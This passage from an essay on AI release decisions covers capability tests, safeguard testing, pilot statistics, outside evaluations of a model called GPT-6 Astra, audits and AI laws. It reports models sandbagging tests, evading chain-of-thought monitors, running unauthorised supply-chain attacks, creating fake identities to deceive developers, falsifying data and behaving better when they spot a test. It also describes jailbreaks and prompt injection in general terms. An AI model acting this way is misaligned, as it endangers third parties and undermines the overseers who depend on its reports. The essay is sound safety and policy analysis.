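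Test results sometimes stop a release. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its permissions and was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had done. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy to explain, but it sets a standard only as good as the predecessor.

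### Tests of what a model can't do

The simplest argument for release is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. In November 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The evidence is a hard test that the model fails, and it can go out of date very quickly.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably have argued that OpenAI's models couldn't take over a hardened network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened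 cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of a typical run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI stressed that its results show the least these models can do. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time, which researchers call weak elicitation. With GPT-3, for example, better prompts alone were enough to produce better code. AISI has found that standard tests cap an agent's computing, and that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears. It also said that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results on Zero Energy, and a well-funded criminal group could supply all of these.

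A model can also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra could underperform in tests without alerting monitors built to catch this. Researchers had told it to do so, so the result doesn't show that Astra hid anything of its own accord. But a low score from a model with this ability needs more supporting evidence than a low score from GPT-3 would have needed.

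Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, and a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it lacks. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and no human defenders were watching the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. For a release decision, though, underestimating a model's ability is the more dangerous error, because the lab may hand out an attack tool rather than just delay a useful product.

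*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, reports that Astra solved none of the firm's "Elite" challenges, although it had improved substantially on the easier levels. This is some reassurance about the hardest attacks, but after Zero Energy it can't be counted on to last long.

### Tests of the safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the lab has to argue that its safeguards keep the ability away from people who would misuse it. The best evidence is that skilled attackers who had plenty of time and knew the safeguards well tried hard to get past them and failed.

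AISI's attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time they needed had risen roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The attackers could still bypass every system they tested in some way. Several hours of expert work will deter casual abusers but not professionals. The work may also stop requiring experts, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

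A high success rate for a safeguard can mislead because attackers can try again. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the method. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its tests by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attack in a series. Gray Swan ran a related test, in which attackers hid harmful instructions in material the model would read while working. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 27.0% of scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra, though much better, would still fail in 8.5%.

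The source of the attacks also matters. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacking programs had written to defeat its earlier models. Half the prompts came from a program that was not used in Astra's training. Otherwise, a good score might have meant only that Astra had learned to recognise old attacks. Even so, people outside a lab have more varied ideas than its own attacking programs. The US government heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of the model's launch.

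### What a quiet pilot proves

Limited release can provide evidence that laboratory tests don't, because users do things that testers didn't think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that the company gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access.

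A pilot in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. Suppose 10,000 people use a model and the lab finds no serious misuse. If a share *p* of all potential users would seriously misuse it, the chance that 10,000 randomly chosen users include no misuser is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 3 in 10,000, and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on *p*. At that rate, 10 million users would include about 3,000 serious misusers. For other pilots that find no misuse, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of users.

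The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the pilot can't rule out 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the lab notices every case. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 6,000 people. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the number of serious misusers among 10 million users after a pilot with 10,000.

| Misusers found in the pilot | Monitoring catches all | Monitoring catches half | Monitoring catches one in ten |
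|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 9,500 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 15,500 | 78,000 |

The case for wider release depends more on how well the lab's monitoring works than on whether it found one misuser or none. A lab that found one and can show that it catches nearly all misusers has a better case than a lab that found none and doesn't know what it missed.

The lab can't measure the detection rate from the pilot alone, because it can't count the cases it missed. It can estimate the rate by asking contractors to pose as abusers. If the monitors catch 10 out of 20, the best estimate is 50%, but a true rate as low as 30% would also be compatible with that result. A 30% rate would raise the bound after a clean pilot to 10,000 people. Real abusers may also hide better than the contractors.

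The same arithmetic applies to a model's own conduct. Before launching Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra produce the last step of each, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of these steps as serious, for example because Astra had bypassed a security control without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol got 73 such flags on the same tasks. The monitor gave neither model its highest-level flag, which is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Finding no such cases in 54,218 tasks is still consistent with a rate of up to about 55 per million. OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation is more informative about risks inside the company than about public use.

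### Why approved users don't represent the public

The figure of 3,000 assumes that the pilot's users are a random sample of the people who will get the model next. They are not, because the lab chose them for seeming trustworthy, and the better its vetting is, the less the pilot shows about release without vetting. Suppose the vetting turned away 95% of would-be misusers and hardly anyone else. Misusers would then be about 20 times as common among the public as in the pilot, and a clean pilot would be consistent with up to 60,000 of them among 10 million people.

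Approved users also know that the lab has their names and is watching a small group closely, so someone with bad intentions might behave well until there are more users. A one-month pilot also won't reveal a fraud that takes three months to prepare. A lab could get better evidence by next admitting a small random sample of ordinary applicants, under the same safeguards it plans to use for everyone.

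No pilot can show that catastrophes are rare enough. Society can probably tolerate 3,000 spammers, but even one person who starts an epidemic is too many. To keep the chance of a catastrophe among 10 million users below 1%, a lab would need the rate per user to be below one in a billion. Showing this would take a pilot with 3 billion users, perfect monitoring and no catastrophes, and the pilot itself could cause one.

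The lab therefore has to build its argument from parts it can test separately. Suppose an attacker must get past the account checks, the filter and the monitoring, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if any trick that defeats the filter also defeats the monitoring, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails the others can limit the damage. This is sensible, but a safety case would also need evidence that the layers fail for different reasons.

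### Added risk and the biology trial

A lab may admit that its model could help someone do harm, but argue that tools people already have would help just as much. Anthropic made this argument in June about the software flaws that Fable 5 had found. To measure the added risk, researchers need to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports this comparison for 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks to work alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

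Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

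The trial gives labs a reason not to rely on written tests alone. Leading models had outscored experts on written questions about laboratory work, yet novices with access to such models were no more likely to finish the work than novices without it. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But the trial is weak evidence that AI adds no risk. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it by more than two and a half times. If five out of 100 novices would succeed at something with the internet alone, a 1.4-fold increase would make it seven. Those two extra successes would matter a great deal if each could start an epidemic. Hong and colleagues also studied novices, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same models.

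The trial also shows how long such evidence takes to produce. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, the models tested were more than a year old.

Comparing a new model with existing ones has another weakness, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the best model already on sale, and every lab considers 10% acceptable. After seven releases the risk has nearly doubled (1.1⁷ is 1.95), although no single increase looked serious. A lab can guard against this by also comparing its model with the tools that were available on a fixed date.

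### Noticing harm and undoing it

A lab can accept more uncertainty about a release if it can stop harm quickly. For its own training and testing, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The total of one hour would be short enough to interrupt an attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

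These are targets, however, and they count time only from detection, which took OpenAI a week after the Hugging Face attack. A surprise drill would be better evidence. Someone at the lab would start a realistic attack in a closed environment without warning the monitoring staff, and the lab would report how long the staff took to stop it.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers tell it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests had found the model more likely to respect security and safety restrictions. This justification is weaker if the monitors detect less, because a low count of violations is then weaker evidence that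 the model behaves well.

Even a lab that stops an attack promptly can't return stolen records or undo a blackout. A lab that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop attacks that use the model, so all its other evidence for wider release must be stronger.

### Independent tests of GPT-6 Astra

A lab could produce all of this evidence itself, about a model it wants to sell. Tests of GPT-6 Astra show why someone else should check. OpenAI and AISI both studied whether the model would attack systems outside its assignment, and they disagreed about whether it was better or worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

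OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby, outside the assignment, from which they could steal the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI presented Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope, but warned that one such test is limited evidence about other tasks.

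AISI tested Astra before its release in a simulation based on real incidents. The model had to solve a hard security exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and its internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers.

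Some of the increase may reflect skill, since these figures count only completed attacks and a weaker model might try and fail. But a completed attack harms its victims whatever the reason it succeeded. A safety case that relied only on OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra had become safer in the same respect in which AISI found it more dangerous.

Astra attacked outside targets far less often when it had clearer instructions. In the summary of AISI's work that OpenAI included in the system card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when nobody had said whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled this out more explicitly. The 12% rate in the first case is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later, and Help Net Security's report doesn't explain the difference. In many runs Astra first asked whether it was allowed to attack, and an automated message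 left the decision to the model. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

#### When the model suspects a test

AISI's main reservation was that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If the model attacked only because it correctly believed that nobody could get hurt, the result exaggerates the danger. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models mistook parts of a real environment for a simulation before they acted outside their instructions. In one of AISI's own routine cyber tests, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. So the behaviour isn't confined to simulations, and outside testers need good isolation as much as the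 labs do.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. The model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. In one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo did not consider low rates of misconduct in its tests substantial evidence either way, because the model recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

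Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, recognises half of the tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, it would misbehave 4% of the time. If it recognised 95% of the tests instead, the same 2% would imply a rate of 40% in real use. The lab can't easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

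#### When the results came out

AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. OpenAI knew the main result before the launch, and the system card included a summary. But outsiders could read AISI's own account, with its comparison between models, only after the decision to release Astra, which they might have wanted to question.

AISI's results came late again with the next release. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. This is relevant because AISI had measured what the model could do without those safeguards. But to support wider release, OpenAI would also need to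 have outsiders test the final version with its safeguards on, and publish the results before the launch.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On the same day that AISI published its Astra results, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs make a written case for safety much earlier, while a model is still in training. Labs would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as something to work towards. OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity.

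*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the lab would review a training run. A written case covers how the lab trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the lab publishes what it learns from investigating serious incidents.

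The dissenting report is probably the best idea in the proposal, because it makes one person responsible for finding what the others would rather not see. The vetoes are less independent than they sound, since everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. The proposal sets no level of risk at which a reviewer would have to use a veto, so it seems to lack the threshold that a safety case most needs. Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

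By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. A model now had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release. Around the end of the month, OpenAI called for shared thresholds that every lab would have to meet before building more capable models. OpenAI left the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post.

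### A checklist, applied to GPT-3

The table lists what a lab should be able to show before it moves a model to the next stage of release. The right-hand column compares each item with what OpenAI had made public when it dropped GPT-3's waiting list in November 2021.

| What the lab should show | GPT-3 in November 2021 |
|---|---|
| A claim that names the new users, the harms and the period | OpenAI cited "safety progress" and listed forbidden uses, but didn't say how much misuse it expected |
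| A threshold, written before the results, that would stop the move | None published |
| Tests of dangerous abilities by people who tried hard to bring them out | Outsiders had shown that GPT-3 could write false news and extremist text |
| Results of skilled attacks on the safeguards | None published, and no error rates for the content filter |
| Pilot data, with the number of users, the cases found and the share of cases that monitoring catches | Over a year of use by many developers, but no such figures |
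| Reasons to think that the new users resemble those in the pilot | None given, though earlier users had needed OpenAI's approval and new ones would not |
| A comparison with what people can already get | Not made, though anyone could download the smaller GPT-J |
| Proof that the lab can notice harm and stop it | OpenAI could cut off a customer at once, but published nothing on how often it noticed harm |
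| An independent check before the decision | None mentioned |

OpenAI's decision to open access to GPT-3 could have been right even though it had not shown publicly that this was safe. GPT-3 could only produce text, so the worst plausible outcome was a lot of spam or propaganda, not a catastrophe. OpenAI could also restore the waiting list if things went badly, and it still reviewed applications before they went live. Its best argument, which it didn't make, may have been that spammers could already use GPT-J without any checks. A reasonable outside reviewer might well have approved the opening on these grounds and asked for figures on misuse within a few months. The same reviewer should have refused GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI had left as many gaps in the evidence, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do serious damage before anyone had those figures.

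## What do outside audits and laws add?

When OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in 2021, no law required an outside check on the decision. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would examine the controls on their most advanced models. An auditor can find faults that a lab has missed or prefers to ignore, and a law can force the lab to fix them. But under most of the audits and laws on offer by the end of 2026, the lab still wrote the standard it had to meet.

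### The White House accord

The companies made their promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

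- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

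The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they could catch problems that a rule about release would miss. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review points out that it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no government agency in charge of compliance. It names no auditors and doesn't specify what would qualify them, what they should test or whether anyone must publish their findings.

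The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. So they may hire the auditor a month before they settle the standards. An auditor who arrives early could help improve the standards, but might also just check whatever the lab already does.

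#### The case for it

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, a preference the vice president praised on the day of the signing. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

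National Law Review gives a better argument than general dislike of regulation, which is that a detailed technical rule may be obsolete within a year, while a duty to have working controls and let an outsider test them could last much longer. If managers want to launch a model despite a bad test result, directors on the board committee who have read the auditor's report can stop them. The accord doesn't require them to, but they would find it harder to claim afterwards that they hadn't known about the result.

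#### The case against it

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster", according to the newsletter AI Central. The newsletter itself objects that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and covers only what every signatory already does. Several of the companies had spent September asking for binding federal oversight before they signed this weaker accord. The claim about existing practice seems roughly right for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is harder to believe of xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index two months earlier. If the companies follow the accord, it will probably have the largest effect on those with the weakest existing practices.

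AI Central also thinks the accord is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress passes such a law, the signatories will have written the rules and will already comply, while smaller companies and open-weight developers will have to pay for new auditors and committees. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has similarly warned that large companies could use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors.

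A law can address the worry about small companies by exempting them. California's main frontier law puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The more plausible risk is that incumbents would make the rules too easy for themselves. A law copied from the accord would let OpenAI choose its own auditor and keep the report private, which would do little to hurt its competitors or protect the public. But rejecting every rule that large labs support would leave those labs free to do as they like.

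### When a broken promise counts as deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if the company makes it in public. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In general, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. If a lab tells hospitals that an independent auditor tests every model before release, and then sells them one that no auditor has tested, the FTC could act against the lab without any law about AI.

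The accord's wording makes such a case difficult. A company that aimed to convene its board committee by 31 January and failed hasn't clearly made a false statement. A lab can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The ban on deception therefore works best against precise promises that a company breaks without withdrawing them, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

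The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated it. So a lab might not face a large penalty until its second deception.

The ban on unfair practices applies even if a company has made no promise. It covers conduct that causes substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. It might apply to a lab whose agents break into other people's systems, though a court would have to decide whether the victims count as consumers.

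According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the FTC's Ferguson has opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. AI Central reports that the inquiry concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents, and that the FTC plans to compel testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC also plans to demand evidence from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

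Auditors working by invitation can't compel executives to testify, so the inquiry could reveal things that voluntary audits can't. But going after METR's evidence might lead labs to admit fewer outsiders, if they expect the outsiders' notes to end up with the FTC. Ferguson is also vice-chair of a federal task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force will report 120 days after Trump announced it, which would be around 1 February 2027.

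### What makes an audit informative

How much an audit reveals depends heavily on the auditor's access. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a serious hidden fault. An auditor who can inspect the models, the lab's records and its tests finds 16 of the 20. Of the 84 models that pass, 4 are faulty, or about 5%. Another auditor has three days, can only send prompts, and finds 4 of the 20. Of the 96 models that pass, 16 are faulty, or about 17%. That is only slightly better than the 20% customers would face with no audit, yet both auditors could issue the same certificate. Apollo Research avoided this problem with GPT-6 Astra by disclosing how little time it had.

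A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client a reason to be lenient. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said in December that his state was considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest without expanding government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The lab could still pay, but into a common fund that a public body would use to hire an auditor for a fixed term. This would require a small office, but the lab could no longer fire an auditor for finding a problem.

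An auditor also needs freedom to publish. If the lab in the example can hide unfavourable reports, the public sees 84 passes and can't tell the 16 failures from models that nobody has audited. Some details have to stay secret because a full description of a flaw would help attackers, but the auditor could still publish the verdict, how much access and time it had, and the number of serious problems that remain unfixed. The lab should be able to remove security secrets from the report, but not change the verdict.

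Somebody must then act on the findings. When OpenAI said it had fixed weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research had found, the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. A stronger arrangement would bar the lab from resuming the work or releasing the model until the auditor had confirmed the fixes.

An audit is wasted if it checks the lab against a poor standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, told the same panel as Fiefia that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. He has an interest in delay, but he is right, as the certified chemical plants showed. Gallagher gives an AI example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this framework defines levels of risk but attaches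 no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting in the United States, where a specialist private board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government decides the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. These bodies could compete to be lenient, so the government would have to revoke their licences when models they had approved turned out badly.

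#### Evaluators inside the lab

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could have better access than any visiting auditor. They could see tests go wrong, watch how staff use an unreleased model, and hear objections to a launch before managers decide on it. With access to the right logs, one might have connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI did.

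The promise is weaker on who chooses and pays the evaluators. The labs decide whom to admit, and no law stops them from ending the arrangement. An evaluator paid by someone else still depends on the lab for access. Evaluators who work beside a lab's staff for a year may also come to share the staff's view of what is reasonable, which was part of the worry about the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA. Short postings and an outside employer would help.

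How useful the evaluators are to everyone else will probably depend on whether they are free to publish. When OpenAI restarted training in October, an evaluator with the right to announce it could have done so that day, three weeks before OpenAI did, while one bound by a confidentiality agreement could have told only OpenAI.

The September promise gave the evaluators no power to stop anything. They may still influence decisions, because managers behave differently when someone is watching. But if a lab rejects their advice, the most they can do is resign, and they need permission to explain why.

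### What the laws change

By late 2026 several laws had turned parts of self-regulation into legal duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares many of these laws up to June 2026 and finds that they broadly agree on method. Developers must assess and reduce their models' risks, write a safety framework, and publish at least a redacted version of it.

The table compares who sets the standard, who checks compliance, and whether anyone outside the lab can stop a release. It describes SB 813 and AB 1405 as proposed in 2025.

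| Law or bill | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks compliance | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators; the state can sue | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | As in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A compulsory outside evaluator | No shutdown provision |
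| California SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state | The same bodies, for developers who want a certificate | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it concerns auditors | Auditors enrolled with a state agency | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act sets broad duties and the code adds detail; each developer writes its own framework | The developer, often with an outside evaluator; the EU's AI Office supervises | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

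California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Lawmakers in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea, which CSIS says met fierce opposition in New York. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, so it has made the largest change to who checks a lab, though the evaluator still starts from the lab's own framework.

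SB 813 would have changed who writes the standard. A certified developer would have gained some protection in court if its model hurt someone. That could attract companies that would otherwise resist outside standards, but a careless certifier could leave victims worse off than they would be without certification. AB 1405 addressed the certifier's side of this problem by having auditors register with the state and letting people report auditors' misconduct. Registration can help expose a bad auditor, but it can't strengthen a weak safety standard.

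EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American state laws. Their strictest duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. As of May 2026, about 15 models fell between the two thresholds and only three, made by OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the higher one, according to an Epoch AI count cited by CSIS. That count probably understates how many labs California's SB 53 covers, since Anthropic wrote a compliance document for that law. The EU's AI Office can also apply the strictest duties to a smaller model that poses a serious risk, which matters as developers get more ability out of less computing.

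The EU code requires outside evaluation, except when a developer can't find suitable experts or its model resembles one already judged safe. A case at Google shows why the second exception might cause trouble. According to Gallagher, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first pointed to its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had done additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that users had been running a new model. Labs shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether a model is similar enough to an earlier one to qualify for the exception.

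The penalties also differ widely. California can impose up to $1 million per violation. New York can impose $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

Besides imposing fines, these laws help by requiring developers to report serious incidents within a set time. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 usually allow 15 days, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York generally allows 72 hours, and the EU code also sets deadlines. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but New York dropped this protection from the RAISE Act. These duties would begin to create the kind of public record King and Lenox used to judge the chemical industry, but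 only if the authorities publish enough of what is reported.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as having "high" ability in cybersecurity. Gallagher, whose article draws on the work of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required particular safeguards at this level against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

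According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack only when a person directs every step is less likely to cause harm on its own. But if OpenAI can't test for long-range autonomy, it can't show that the model lacks it, so the cautious choice would have been to apply the safeguards. That would have taken time and money, but waiting for a test that doesn't exist would let the lab put off the safeguards indefinitely.

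SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so California's attorney general can take the matter to court. Without the law, the Midas Project could only have complained. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant, so its ruling would not show whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe to release.

If OpenAI lost, it would pay at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher notes that investors valued the company at $730 billion, so a single fine would be like $1 to a household worth $730,000. OpenAI could also rewrite the disputed sentence, as long as it published the change and its reasons. A judgment might still embarrass OpenAI in front of customers, and fines for many violations could add up, but the total would hardly affect a decision about when to launch.

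The Illinois approach would probably have revealed the disagreement earlier, because an outside evaluator would have had to interpret the same framework. Under the EU code, officials can also compare a developer's conduct with requirements it didn't write. Either would be an improvement, but only officials with the power to hold back a release could have settled the question before customers got the model.

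A more precise rule would have made the dispute easier to resolve. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. An auditor could check that number in an afternoon. But xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, so even a numerical rule needs to specify which models it covers.

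When a law enforces whatever a lab has written, the lab has a reason to promise less. xAI's precise limit exposed it to criticism that a vaguer policy would have avoided, and Anthropic gave California a thinner document than its main safety policy. Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by requiring every framework to state, for example, a limit for each kind of catastrophic risk, the test that measures it, and what the lab will do if a model exceeds it. The lab would still have some freedom to choose the test, but it couldn't comply by promising nothing.

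### Federal bills after the midterms

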